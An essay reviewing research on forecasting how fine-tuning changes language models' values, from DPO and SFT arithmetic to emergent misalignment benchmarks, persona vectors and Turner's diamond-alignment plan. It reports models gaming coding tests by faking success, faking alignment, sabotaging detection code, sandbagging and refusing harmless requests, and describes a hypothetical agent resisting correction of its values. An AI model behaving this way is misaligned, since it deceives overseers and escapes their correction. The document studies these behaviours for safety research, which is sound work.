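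Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could remove an unwanted preference, using eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Another round of SFT brought all of them to balance when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on an even mixture changed the models little. With DPO, the most one-sided models reached balance only when a clear majority of the answers came from the opposing group.

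The formulas for the two methods account for most of this. Consider the odds that a model gives one group's answer instead of the other's. If SFT runs until it fits the data as well as possible, the odds become

odds_new = p / (1 − p)

The old odds do not appear. The same calculation for DPO gives

odds_new = odds_old × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that Liu and colleagues put at 0.1, so the exponent is 10. With an even mixture, p / (1 − p) is 1 and the odds stay as they were. With a 60% majority they change by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which shows why DPO exaggerates. A model with odds of 99 to 1 for one group would need about 61% of the new preferences to favour the other.

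Real training stops before it reaches these limits, and adjusting the weights for one question affects the answers to others. SFT also ran with a learning rate 40 times that of DPO, which must have helped it overwrite the effects of earlier training. Still, the formulas predict the main contrast before any training is run.

GRPO can fail completely when the opposing answer is rare. Each update compares eight answers that the model has just given. If the model gives the opposing answer only 1% of the time, 92% of these groups will contain no example of it to reinforce. Routes that combined DPO and GRPO were the worst at undoing preferences. With GRPO last, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models could not reach balance with any mixture. With DPO last, this was true of three Llama models, seven Qwen models and no OLMo models.

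These differences between models are relevant to the shard theorists' thesis that architecture matters little. The three models are about the same size and went through the same fine-tuning in the same order, yet OLMo responded very differently to a change in training route. The models' pretraining also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But it shows that a forecaster can't assume a rule about training order found in one model will hold for another.

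Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, explain the durability of learned behaviour by the agent's memory of past rewards. Their idealised agent counts how often it has been rewarded for completing a task and for following a rule, and chooses between the two with probabilities proportional to those counts. Suppose both counts start at one and the agent then meets 100 situations that reward the rule. It would take 100 situations that reward only the task to bring it back to even odds. After 1,000 situations that reward the rule, it would take 1,000 that reward only the task.

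This protection has limits. In the case with 100 situations, ten that reward only the task already raise the chance of breaking the rule to about 10%. If the agent remembers only the last 50 situations, 25 that reward only the task raise that chance to 50%, however long the agent spent learning the rule. In the experiments on opinions, SFT resembled the agent with a short memory, while DPO retained more of the earlier training. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks and do not claim that language models work the same way.

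### Same answers, different histories

Liu and colleagues tested whether models that reach the same answers through different training are equally hard to change. They measured how often an intervention switched a model's answer from that of the group it agreed with to that of the opposing group. The table shows Llama models that agreed mainly with Democrats after two stages of training, sorted by their preference after the first stage.

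| Preference after the first stage | A prompt that orders the opposing answer | Partly reversing the last stage's weight changes | More fine-tuning on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had once agreed with Republicans almost never changed their answers in response to the prompt, but many of their answers switched when the researchers partly reversed the last stage of training. The switch is expected, since that stage had made these models agree with Democrats. Their resistance to the prompt is more surprising. It may reflect the strength of their final preferences, because the Democratic group includes every model with an agreement score above 0.6 and so can contain scores as different as 0.65 and 0.99. The table also covers only one model family and one pair of groups. Even so, testing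 only the final answers would have missed large differences in how easily the models change.

A model's training history can also affect other models that are trained on its answers. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the preferences of the model that had supplied their data. This change in political opinions would be hard to predict from the arithmetic solutions. The effect was larger when the model supplying the data had finished training with GRPO than when it had finished with DPO, though the GRPO and DPO models agreed with their preferred groups to a similar degree.

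In principle, though, the past can act only through the present state. Each training update depends on the current weights, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and the next examples. If θ_t stands for the weights at step t, m_t for those running averages and F for all the training still to come, then

P(V | θ_t, m_t, F, past history) = P(V | θ_t, m_t, F)

Two models that give the same answers but change at different rates must therefore already differ in their weights. The results on flipping show that training history matters in ways the agreement score doesn't capture, but they cannot show that it matters beyond its effect on the network's current state.

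Forecasters can read little from billions of weights, so they need to know whether a network's training history adds anything to the measurements they can make. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested this on small networks with two hidden layers. Each network trained on twelve short tasks that were repetitive, varied or in conflict, and then on one task common to all the networks. At four points during the common task, they copied the network, trained the copy for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how much it improved. They tried to predict this improvement from 748 measurements of the current network, with and without a compact summary of its history.

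Hofmann and Mäder also checked whether the test could detect hidden differences. Multiplying the weights leading into certain units by some number and dividing the weights leading out by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but changes how the network responds to further training. The first such changes they tried had too small an effect to meet their preset threshold. Stronger changes met it in a second round, which they ran after seeing the first prediction results. So two networks can behave identically in every situation and still learn differently afterwards, and no purely behavioural test could tell them apart.

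Hofmann and Mäder had required in advance that the history reduce the error by at least 10%, but it raised the error by 21%, with a 90% interval from a 92% increase to an 8% reduction. A simpler summary of the history made almost no difference. However, the test used six networks, and they estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take roughly 200 or more. In a separate set of 1,560 runs, history helped forecast the final error early in training. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, it cut the forecasting error by 30% compared with assuming that the current error would persist, but this advantage was gone after 48 passes.

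They make no claim about language models, and 748 measurements are far more than a single agreement score. Liu and colleagues' own data suggest they could also have measured confidence. When trained on an even mixture, models were unsure of their answers after SFT alone but very sure after SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, although both kinds of model were close to neutral. A fairer test of the effect of training history would match models on confidence as well as answers, then check whether their histories still predict how easily they change.

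Even a perfect measurement of a model's present state would help only a developer who has already begun training. Before a run starts, the developer can measure only the starting model, and has to forecast the trained model's values from the planned data and their order.

### Cheating with and without permission

In opinion training, the data specify the answers the model should give, but reinforcement learning can teach a model something nobody intended, such as how to cheat. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes models that learned to exploit coding tests and then behaved badly in unrelated safety tests. Brennan and colleagues include these models among their examples of agents that meet their goals but break rules.

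The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, through documents describing them or through the prompt. They then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with a success signal, so that the grader counted untested code as correct.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behavior also worsened in tests unrelated to coding rewards, in ways the training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with users who had malicious aims, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of cases.

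Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, so a developer who checked the model only in chats would have missed it. Shard theorists describe this kind of dependence on context.

When one line in the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the final level of misconduct fell by 75–90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. In a simpler demonstration, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model answered in capitals but in English. They suggest that training has to change the model's general behaviour less to produce a trait when the prompt already accounts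 for it.

A theory that predicted values from rewards alone would get the cheating experiment wrong. It would predict the same values with or without the added line, because the same trick earned the same reward in both cases. Shard theory's definition of reinforcement history avoids this mistake because it includes situations as well as actions and rewards, and the prompt is part of the situation. Each update strengthens whatever computations led to the action under that prompt. Those may include computations linked to deceiving people if the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, but if the prompt permits cheating, following instructions may be enough to produce it.

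This explanation came after the result, and others are possible. The model might have learned the same bad tendencies in both cases but tied them to the added line, so that they rarely appear without it. Putting the line back after training would help distinguish the two explanations. The wider misconduct should return if the line triggers it, but if the bad tendencies never formed, the model should cheat on tests and otherwise behave well.

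Either way, the line's effect depends on what its words mean to the model, which the model learned in pretraining. Someone who had read the rewards, the code and the prompts could not have predicted how far the misconduct would spread without knowing something about how the model connects cheating with other conduct.

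## Forecasting values from the training data

The Anthropic models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in situations where training had never rewarded misbehavior. Researchers had already seen a simpler version of this effect, called emergent misalignment, after supervised fine-tuning on narrow sets of flawed examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model open questions on subjects other than programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining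 that the user needed it for a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. As with inoculation prompting, the framing of the request changed what the model learned from identical answers.

Edward Turner and colleagues, who later produced the effect in much smaller models, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The experts had information about the inputs, since the 6,000 examples, the starting model and the training method were all fixed before the run, but they had no reliable way to predict the result from them. Still, one surprising experiment is weak evidence about how well people forecast in general, because surprising results attract the most attention. Measuring forecasting skill requires many questions, including many where nothing unusual happens.

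### A benchmark for forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions covering 17 language models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The task in each question is to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given fault emerge. The faults include flattery, deception, seeking power, refusing harmless requests, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

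Ten of the datasets each show one fault in one subject, such as an assistant praising flawed business plans, supporting medical answers with invented statistics, or giving half-hearted help with code. GPT-4o wrote the answers and GPT-5 confirmed that the fault was present. The team kept only the answers that a monitor for unsafe content did not flag, so the data look harmless at a glance. Six more datasets contain checked questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two collections of real training conversations, some left clean and some with faulty examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

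To measure a fault, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four replies, one of which shows the fault. For example, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and the faulty reply agrees enthusiastically. The model answers each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The fault rate is the share of answers that pick the faulty reply.

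A fault counts as "emerged" only if the change passes two tests. The increase must be consistent across the 200 questions, according to a standard test for paired data (the one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with p below 0.05). The average increase Δ must also exceed the drift that harmless training causes in the same model:

Δ > μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the change in that fault after fine-tuning on the six harmless question-and-answer datasets. The multiplier K is chosen for each model so that, on average, no more than 5% of harmless runs pass. As an invented example, suppose harmless training raises a model's flattery rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 4. The threshold is then 1.4 percentage points, so a rise from 3% to 5% would pass but a rise from 3% to 4% would not.

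These thresholds can be very low. In 15% of the emerged cases outside the harmless datasets, the rise was less than one point, far below the 20% in Betley's experiment. "Emerged" therefore means only that a rise was detectable, not that the model became dangerous. The main results do not depend on these small rises, though. When Chen and colleagues required a rise of at least two points, their best forecaster scored slightly better.

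The forecasters were fitted on results from the 12 weaker models, then tested on 426 questions that paired the five most capable models with datasets the forecasters had not learned from. The fault emerged in 95 of them, or 22%.

### Asking a language model

The simplest forecaster is a language model that reads about the planned training and estimates the probability that a fault will emerge. Chen and colleagues gave 17 leading models a description of the fault, ten sample questions, 100 examples from the dataset, the target model's starting fault rate and the definition of "emerged". The results were close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.653, the highest from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

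Models were no better at forecasting changes in themselves, with an AUROC of 0.448. Chen and colleagues caution that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so this may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of self-knowledge. In a check with two models, showing the forecasters more of the data did not help either, as forecasts were best with 100 examples and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

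Three of the leading models forecast better when they were given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. Their AUROC rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first such result. This is useful to a developer who can do trial runs on small models, but avoiding such runs is part of the purpose of forecasting.

The best forecaster used a simple regression to combine four signals, all available before the target model trains on the dataset. The table compares it with other forecasters, and lower Brier scores are better.

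| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every case | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| How often each fault emerged in earlier runs | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Open-weight language model fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The regression clearly beats the second row, which is the fairest baseline, but by less than it beats chance. Faults also emerged about as often as it predicted. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because they were given the threshold rule but not the numbers, while the regression was fitted to results that already reflected each model's threshold. The margin also depends on which models and datasets are in the test set. Over 200 random splits of the data, the regression's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

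### What the four signals measure

The first signal, α, is the share of earlier runs in which the fault emerged. This share is also the forecast in the second row of the table.

Two signals come from reading the dataset. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some examples, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards the fault in question. The first signal, γ, is this score averaged over five readings. The second, broader signal, B, is the highest γ that the dataset receives for any of the 16 faults. For example, a hypothetical collection of flattering business advice might score 20 for deception and 85 for flattery, its highest score. For a question about deception, γ would then be 20 and B would be 85.

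The last signal, b, is how often the target model already picks the bad reply before fine-tuning. The regression combines the four like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

Here p is the forecast probability, and each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average over the runs used for fitting. If all four signals are average, p is 12%. Raising α by one standard deviation brings p to 27%. B and γ have a correlation of 0.97, so datasets with a high B nearly always have a high γ. Raising both by about one standard deviation brings p to 49%.

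B has the largest weight because a dataset that produced one fault usually produced several. The correlation between a dataset's B and the number of faults it produced was 0.79. Researchers who study emergent misalignment explain this by saying that fine-tuning brings out a general bad character in the model, which affects many kinds of conduct. If they are right, whether training on flattering business advice will make a model deceptive depends more on how strongly the data display any bad character than on whether they contain lies.

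However, the regression is weak evidence for that explanation. When Chen and colleagues refitted it without B, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.797 to 0.809. Removing γ instead gave 0.802. The two signals are so similar that either can replace the other, and the odd negative weight on γ is a side effect of including both. Removing both lowered the AUROC to 0.736, so reading the data does improve the prediction. It is still unclear whether a dataset's strongest fault matters more than its match with the fault in question.

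α was the only signal the regression could not do without, since its AUROC fell to 0.655 when the team removed it. But α is no help to a developer who is worried about one fault and has to choose between datasets, because it is the same for all of them. Among cases that share a fault, α alone scores exactly 0.5, and the full regression scores about 0.79.

In the regression, only b depends on the target model, and the evidence that b matters disappears after accounting for the many cases that share a dataset. So the method ranks datasets by how hazardous they are, and gives nearly the same forecast for every model. Chen and colleagues think the clearest way to improve it is to get a better signal from the model itself.

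### From multiple choice to conversation

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean training data. Their pipeline forecasts which faults a dataset will produce, has a language model remove the examples that show those faults, and repeats this until no forecast is above its harmless baseline. In a test mixture that included sandbagged coding help, the language model found 2% of the sandbagged examples without the forecasts and 21% with them.

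The pipeline removed 244 of 1,000 real conversations. Models trained on the rest picked slightly fewer bad replies than models trained on all of them. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better than removing the ones the pipeline chose. The original 1,000 conversations contained little misconduct, and most of the differences were tiny. The pipeline had more to remove when the team replaced a tenth of the data with flattering business advice, and it cut the added misconduct by 26% in one open model and 59% in another.

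The results were weaker in open conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one language model talks at length with the model being tested and another rates the tested model's conduct from 1 to 10, with higher scores more worrying. They ran 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1. The original scored 2.82, the version trained on all the conversations 2.95, and the version trained on the cleaned data 2.91. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. In audits of up to ten turns, the cleaned data showed no advantage.

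The audits tested a way of using the forecasts, not the forecasts themselves. Someone could test the forecasts directly by fine-tuning some models on data with high forecast probabilities and others on data with low ones, then comparing how the models behave in conversation. So far, the AUROC of 0.801 applies only to multiple-choice questions.

### Which values change together

A developer who trains a model to be honest also wants to know what this will do to its tact, its caution and its willingness to help. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* measured such side effects on a large scale. (Its authors, Liu and colleagues, are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained models on survey opinions.)

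The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and noticing signs of distress. They trained a separate model on each of 49 values, because public preference data contained too few examples of the other 17. They trained each model with either DPO on 4,000 preference pairs or SFT on 5,000 written examples. They measured all 66 values in every model, using situations in which two values recommend different actions. This produced a table with 49 rows and 66 columns, in which the entry G(v₁, v₂) is the effect on value v₂ of training on v₁. They made eight such tables, one for each pairing of four base models with the two training methods.

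G is the share of the available room defined earlier. If learning to avoid a preachy tone lowered a model's score for noticing distress from 0.60 to 0.45 (invented numbers), that entry would be −0.25.

A single table has 3,234 such entries, and filling it in takes 49 training runs. Forecasting the entries could save most of that work.

The most obvious forecast, that values with similar descriptions will change together, was almost useless when Liu and colleagues tested it. For example, training on "giving honest feedback" might be expected to raise "pointing out obvious flaws" because the two sound alike. Liu and colleagues turned each description into a list of numbers with a standard language tool and used the similarity between two lists as the forecast. Its rank correlation with the real effects was 0.05.

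Forecasts based on the model's own activations did much better, with a correlation of 0.45. One way to make them uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Alignment Forecasting*) introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the vector for candour, a researcher collects candid and evasive replies to the same prompts, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the averages:

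v = average activations on candid replies − average activations on evasive replies

The researcher repeats this at each layer and keeps the vector that changes the model's behavior most when added to its activations. Team Shard made its cheese vector in a similar way.

The forecast for the effect of training on v₁ is then the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

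The cosine similarity between the vectors for two values is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It can be used to forecast how training on one value will affect the other. The reasoning is that if training on candour shifts the model's activations along the candour vector, it also shifts them along any vector that points in a similar direction. If the candour and tact vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in some model, the forecast would be that training on one reduces the other.

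Similarity is limited as a forecast because it is the same in both directions, while the effects of training may not be. Training on candour might reduce tact a great deal while training on tact barely affects candour. Liu and colleagues estimated how well any symmetric forecast could do by comparing the real table with a version that averages the two directions, and got a correlation of about 0.89. The vectors' correlation of 0.45 is about half that and accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The forecast can therefore suggest which side effects to check first, but it cannot replace checking.

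The vectors came from generic example replies, not from the data or tests of the training experiments, so the forecast can be made before anyone has assembled a training set. For the same reason, two datasets that teach candour in different ways get the same forecast, even though the insecure code that Betley's team trained on had different effects depending on the request it answered.

Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to examine the training data directly. They compare each answer in the dataset with the answer the untrained model would have given to the same prompt, and measure how much further the dataset's answer lies along the vector:

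ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′)) · v / |v|

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the answer in the data, yᵢ′ the model's own answer, and h the average activations over an answer. If the dataset's answers lie much further towards flattery than the model's own, training should push the model towards flattery. This measure flagged datasets that later changed a model's character, including some whose faults were not obvious on reading. It requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also needs a vector for each trait, so it may miss surprises like the one Betley's team found, because researchers are unlikely to make vectors for traits they don't suspect.

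Liu and colleagues also trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, one set per copy. They predicted that a model would hold to its values more firmly if the six persona vectors pointed in similar directions. To test this, they inserted a reply that violated the trained values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model then followed its values or the inserted reply. How firmly the models held to their values had a correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the vectors. The correlation with the similarity of the values' descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. A designer could use the vectors' similarity to choose between lists of values before training, which is a small step towards inverse design.

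### A line between two kinds of question

Emergent misalignment varies greatly in strength from run to run, but Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that much of this variation follows a simple pattern. They fine-tuned models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on those topics and on others, such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity. They did the same for flattery, fine-tuning on legal or medical questions. A language model judged each reply.

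The five models were two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3, the open model OLMo 3, and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. The team varied the learning rate from one at which the models learned almost nothing to one that could push the share of unsafe answers close to 100%. They also varied other settings, including the amount of data and the number of weights that training could change.

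For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of bad replies on the subject of the training data, p_out is the rate on another subject, and α and β are the intercept and slope of the line. This α is unrelated to the fault frequency above. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Earlier researchers found similar lines relating classifiers' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

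Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, and the intercept is −1 (an invented value). The probit of 90% is 1.28. With a slope of 0.63, the predicted probit for home repair is −1 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.19, or a rate of 42%. With a slope of 0.37, it is −0.53, or a rate of 30%. The table adds two other starting rates.

| Unsafe medical advice | Home repair, slope 0.63 | Home repair, slope 0.37 |
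|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |
| 99% | 68% | 44% |

With the same intercept, the two lines meet at 50%, so the slope matters most when a model has learned the bad conduct thoroughly.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line could predict results for a new model. They fitted it to four of the models, then used it to predict the fifth model's rates on other subjects from its rate on the trained subject. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing that model's average. The median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below 0. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both behaviors, so the higher score for flattery may mainly reflect a wider spread of rates. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a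 rate of 20% from one of 70%, but too large for a developer who needs to know whether a rate is 1% or 5%.

The largest exception was OLMo 3. After training on extreme sports, it had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The line fitted to the other four models predicted OLMo's rate of unsafe cooking advice with an R² of −6.81, partly because that rate hardly varied. A developer cannot know beforehand whether a new model will behave like OLMo.

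Rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Given the team's own instructions, the judge classed 25.4% of 547,156 replies about medicine and home repair as unsafe, but only 4.3% when given the instructions Betley's team had used. The results still fell close to a line under either set of instructions, with broadly similar slopes, so a forecast of the line is more robust than a forecast of the rate.

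Developers cannot use the line to forecast values before training, because they must first measure p_in in the trained model. They also need earlier runs for the same pair of subjects. The line can save them from testing every subject after each run, and they could use it before training if they could also forecast p_in. Forecasting p_in may be the easier half of the problem, since p_in concerns conduct that the data directly demonstrate.

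### What the depth of training changes

Developers often try to limit unwanted side effects of training with measures such as lowering the learning rate or penalising large weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these measures mostly move a model along the line. The model gives less unsafe advice about cooking because it has also learned less from the medical data. For one Qwen model, changing the penalty on weights or the number of adjustable weights changed the line's slope by at most 0.13.

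Changing which layers can learn had a larger effect. The slope from medical questions to home repair was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Training the last three gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. A lower slope may not mean less misconduct if the intercept differs, so the team also compared runs with nearly the same rate of misconduct on the trained subject. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers led to less unsafe advice on other subjects in 94.4% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. At low rates, the two methods hardly differed.

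The depth of the trained layers made almost no difference to how flattery spread. Models that learned to flatter people on legal questions did so about as often on finance, security and sport. To use the method, a developer would therefore need to know beforehand whether a given fault behaves like unsafe advice or like flattery.

Nobody yet knows why depth matters. One idea is that some layers hold the features that make a behaviour spread widely, and that changing those layers spreads it. The team tested this by adding a vector for unsafe conduct to the activations of an unchanged model. The vector had the strongest effect in the middle layers, while the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. If the idea were right in its simplest form, the two methods should have pointed to the same layers.

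### Theories or regularities

Simon and colleagues say a theory should make quantitative predictions and state where they apply. The probit line makes quantitative predictions, but people found its limits only by trying it, as with OLMo. It is like a tide table, which is reliable for a harbour with past records but can't be made for one without them. With a theory, we could calculate the slope for a new pair of subjects, as Newton's theory of gravity let people calculate tides from the positions of the moon and sun and the shape of the sea.

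Chen and colleagues' forecasting method is even further from a theory. Its central measurement is another language model's assessment of the data, and nobody knows in detail what that assessment is based on. The method could still be useful, since insurers forecast house fires well without a theory of combustion. But its success doesn't show how to change the data to produce a chosen value, beyond removing the worst examples.

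Persona vectors come closest to an explanation. They suggest that training moves a model's activations in some direction and that values change according to how closely they align with it. This can be tested, since it implies, for instance, that side effects are roughly the same in both directions. The ceiling of 0.89 suggests that this holds fairly well. But the correlation of 0.45 means that most of the variation comes from something else, such as features of the training data that a single vector per value cannot capture, or errors in the vectors.

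None of these methods came from shard theory, though some results bear on it. Under shard theory, a tendency reinforced in one context should be strongest in similar contexts. Unsafe medical advice usually spread only partly to other subjects, as this would suggest, but flattery spread almost completely. A shard theorist could answer that the relevant context was a user stating an opinion, which also happens in legal and financial questions. That may be right, but it again relies on a loose definition of "similar". The line could help make the definition precise, because its slope and intercept measure how similar two contexts are for a particular kind of conduct. A theorist would have to predict those numbers from the contexts before seeing the trained models.

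### Does the architecture matter?

Shard theorists also claim that a network's architecture has little effect on the values it acquires, and these studies are the best evidence so far for that claim. A single line fitted four transformers and Falcon Mamba reasonably well, although Falcon Mamba's design is quite different. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between persona vectors was much the same in their four base models, under both training methods. The average rank correlation was 0.84, so the vectors most similar to candour in one model were mostly the most similar to it in another. Chen and colleagues' regression also predicted the results for five unseen models fairly well, using almost no information about them.

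Other results count against the view that architecture and everything else about the starting model hardly matter. Chen and colleagues divided the variation in whether faults emerged among several sources. The dataset accounted for 33%, the kind of fault for 8% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, although this figure also includes measurement noise. If the view were right, the last two shares should be small.

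The probit line also supports a weaker claim than the one shard theorists make. It shows only that models with similar rates of bad conduct on one subject tend to have similar rates on another. The five models often reached very different rates after training, and two models at opposite ends of the line have quite different values.

In all three studies, models that differ in architecture also differ in pretraining. OLMo and Qwen learned from different text, so OLMo's unusual slope could be due to either its text or its design. Most pretraining texts also draw on the same public web, and this overlap could explain why the vectors form similar patterns in different models. To separate the effects of architecture and text, researchers would have to pretrain a transformer and a network like Falcon Mamba on the same text in the same order, then fine-tune both on the same unsafe medical advice.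 They would also need several seeds of each, to check that the two designs differ more than copies of the same design do.

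## Whether predictions would hold for more capable systems

Chen and colleagues' forecasts held up fairly well on models stronger than those used to fit them, but each of the stronger models had only a short round of fine-tuning. Shard theorists need to predict across a much larger gap in capability, from weak systems to ones that may become more capable than people. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is the most concrete account of how designers might give such a system a chosen value.

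### Training a machine to want diamonds

Turner imagines an AI that acquires and makes a great many diamonds. Diamonds are much easier to describe than human values, so the example isolates the question of whether designers can give an AI a value they choose. He counts the plan as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it keeps making diamonds. He doesn't require the AI to care only about diamonds, which he thinks would be extremely hard to achieve. He made up many of the details to find the gaps in his understanding, and he thought language models were more likely to lead to general intelligence than the robot in his story.

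A large network first learns to predict several kinds of data, including more material about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. At this point, the plan already relies on the prediction that the network will form a concept of diamonds like the human one.

Engineers next use RL to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. A rule such as "approach shiny things" would earn the same reward at first, so they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner expects the updates to settle on "if a diamond is near, go to it", a simple rule that uses concepts the network already has and separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. This step of the plan requires predicting which concept the reward will attach to.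 Turner notes that the concept depends on the neural tangent kernel, the quantity K in the linear formula for small updates, which designers could in principle calculate beforehand.

A commenter objected that people will mislabel some objects, so the robot may learn to predict what the labellers will do instead of which objects are diamonds. Turner answered that the plan doesn't need a reward that grades every imaginable situation correctly. He expects the diamond-shard to weaken smoothly as engineers make more mistakes, except that a very weak shard might never connect to the robot's planning. Researchers could test this on small networks by giving the wrong reward in, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of cases.

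The tasks then become harder, from simulated chess to difficult mazes, and each ends beside a diamond. Each task strengthens the skills it uses, but every reward strengthens the diamond-shard. Turner therefore expects the diamond-shard to become the strongest influence on the robot. He also expects a shard for seeking power, which helps with many tasks, and weaker shards for reward and human approval. To make the robot care about the number of diamonds, engineers penalise it for taking two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. This stage of the plan requires predicting how strong the shards will be relative to each other.

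Eventually the agent begins to model itself, because it can't predict what it will see next without predicting what it will do. It learns that training changes its values. If it still cares mainly about diamonds, it can foresee that changing its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the change. Turner suggests that it could test each update on a copy of itself, or return to an earlier version if its values shifted. The designers need to predict beforehand that the diamond-shard will be in control at this point, because the agent may no longer let them correct it.

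Finally, the agent settles the conflicts among its shards. Suppose seeing some nearby diamonds would make it miss a chance to get 100 more elsewhere. It could collect the distant ones first and look at the nearby ones later, so it rewrites itself to follow one consistent policy. The plan depends on predicting that diamonds will dominate this policy. Turner also notes that the agent may start out thinking of itself as a robot and then discover that it is a program running on many servers. It is hard to say what a desire to be near diamonds would become after that.

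### How reliable the predictions would have to be

The plan needs at least five things to go as predicted. The right concept has to form, the reward has to attach to it, the diamond-shard has to outgrow the others, the agent has to protect it, and it has to prevail when the agent settles its conflicts. If each has an 80% chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five go right is about 33% (0.8⁵).

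Designers can improve these odds when they can detect a failure and start again. Turner argues that the concept and the shard form early in training, long before the agent could deceive anyone, so both should be fairly easy to check with tools for inspecting networks. If designers can retrain until both come out right, the plan's chance of success rises to 51% (0.8³). Each of the three later predictions would need to be about 97% reliable for the plan to have a 90% chance. Turner concedes that predicting whether the diamond-shard will resist removal by other shards probably requires a better theory of how values form.

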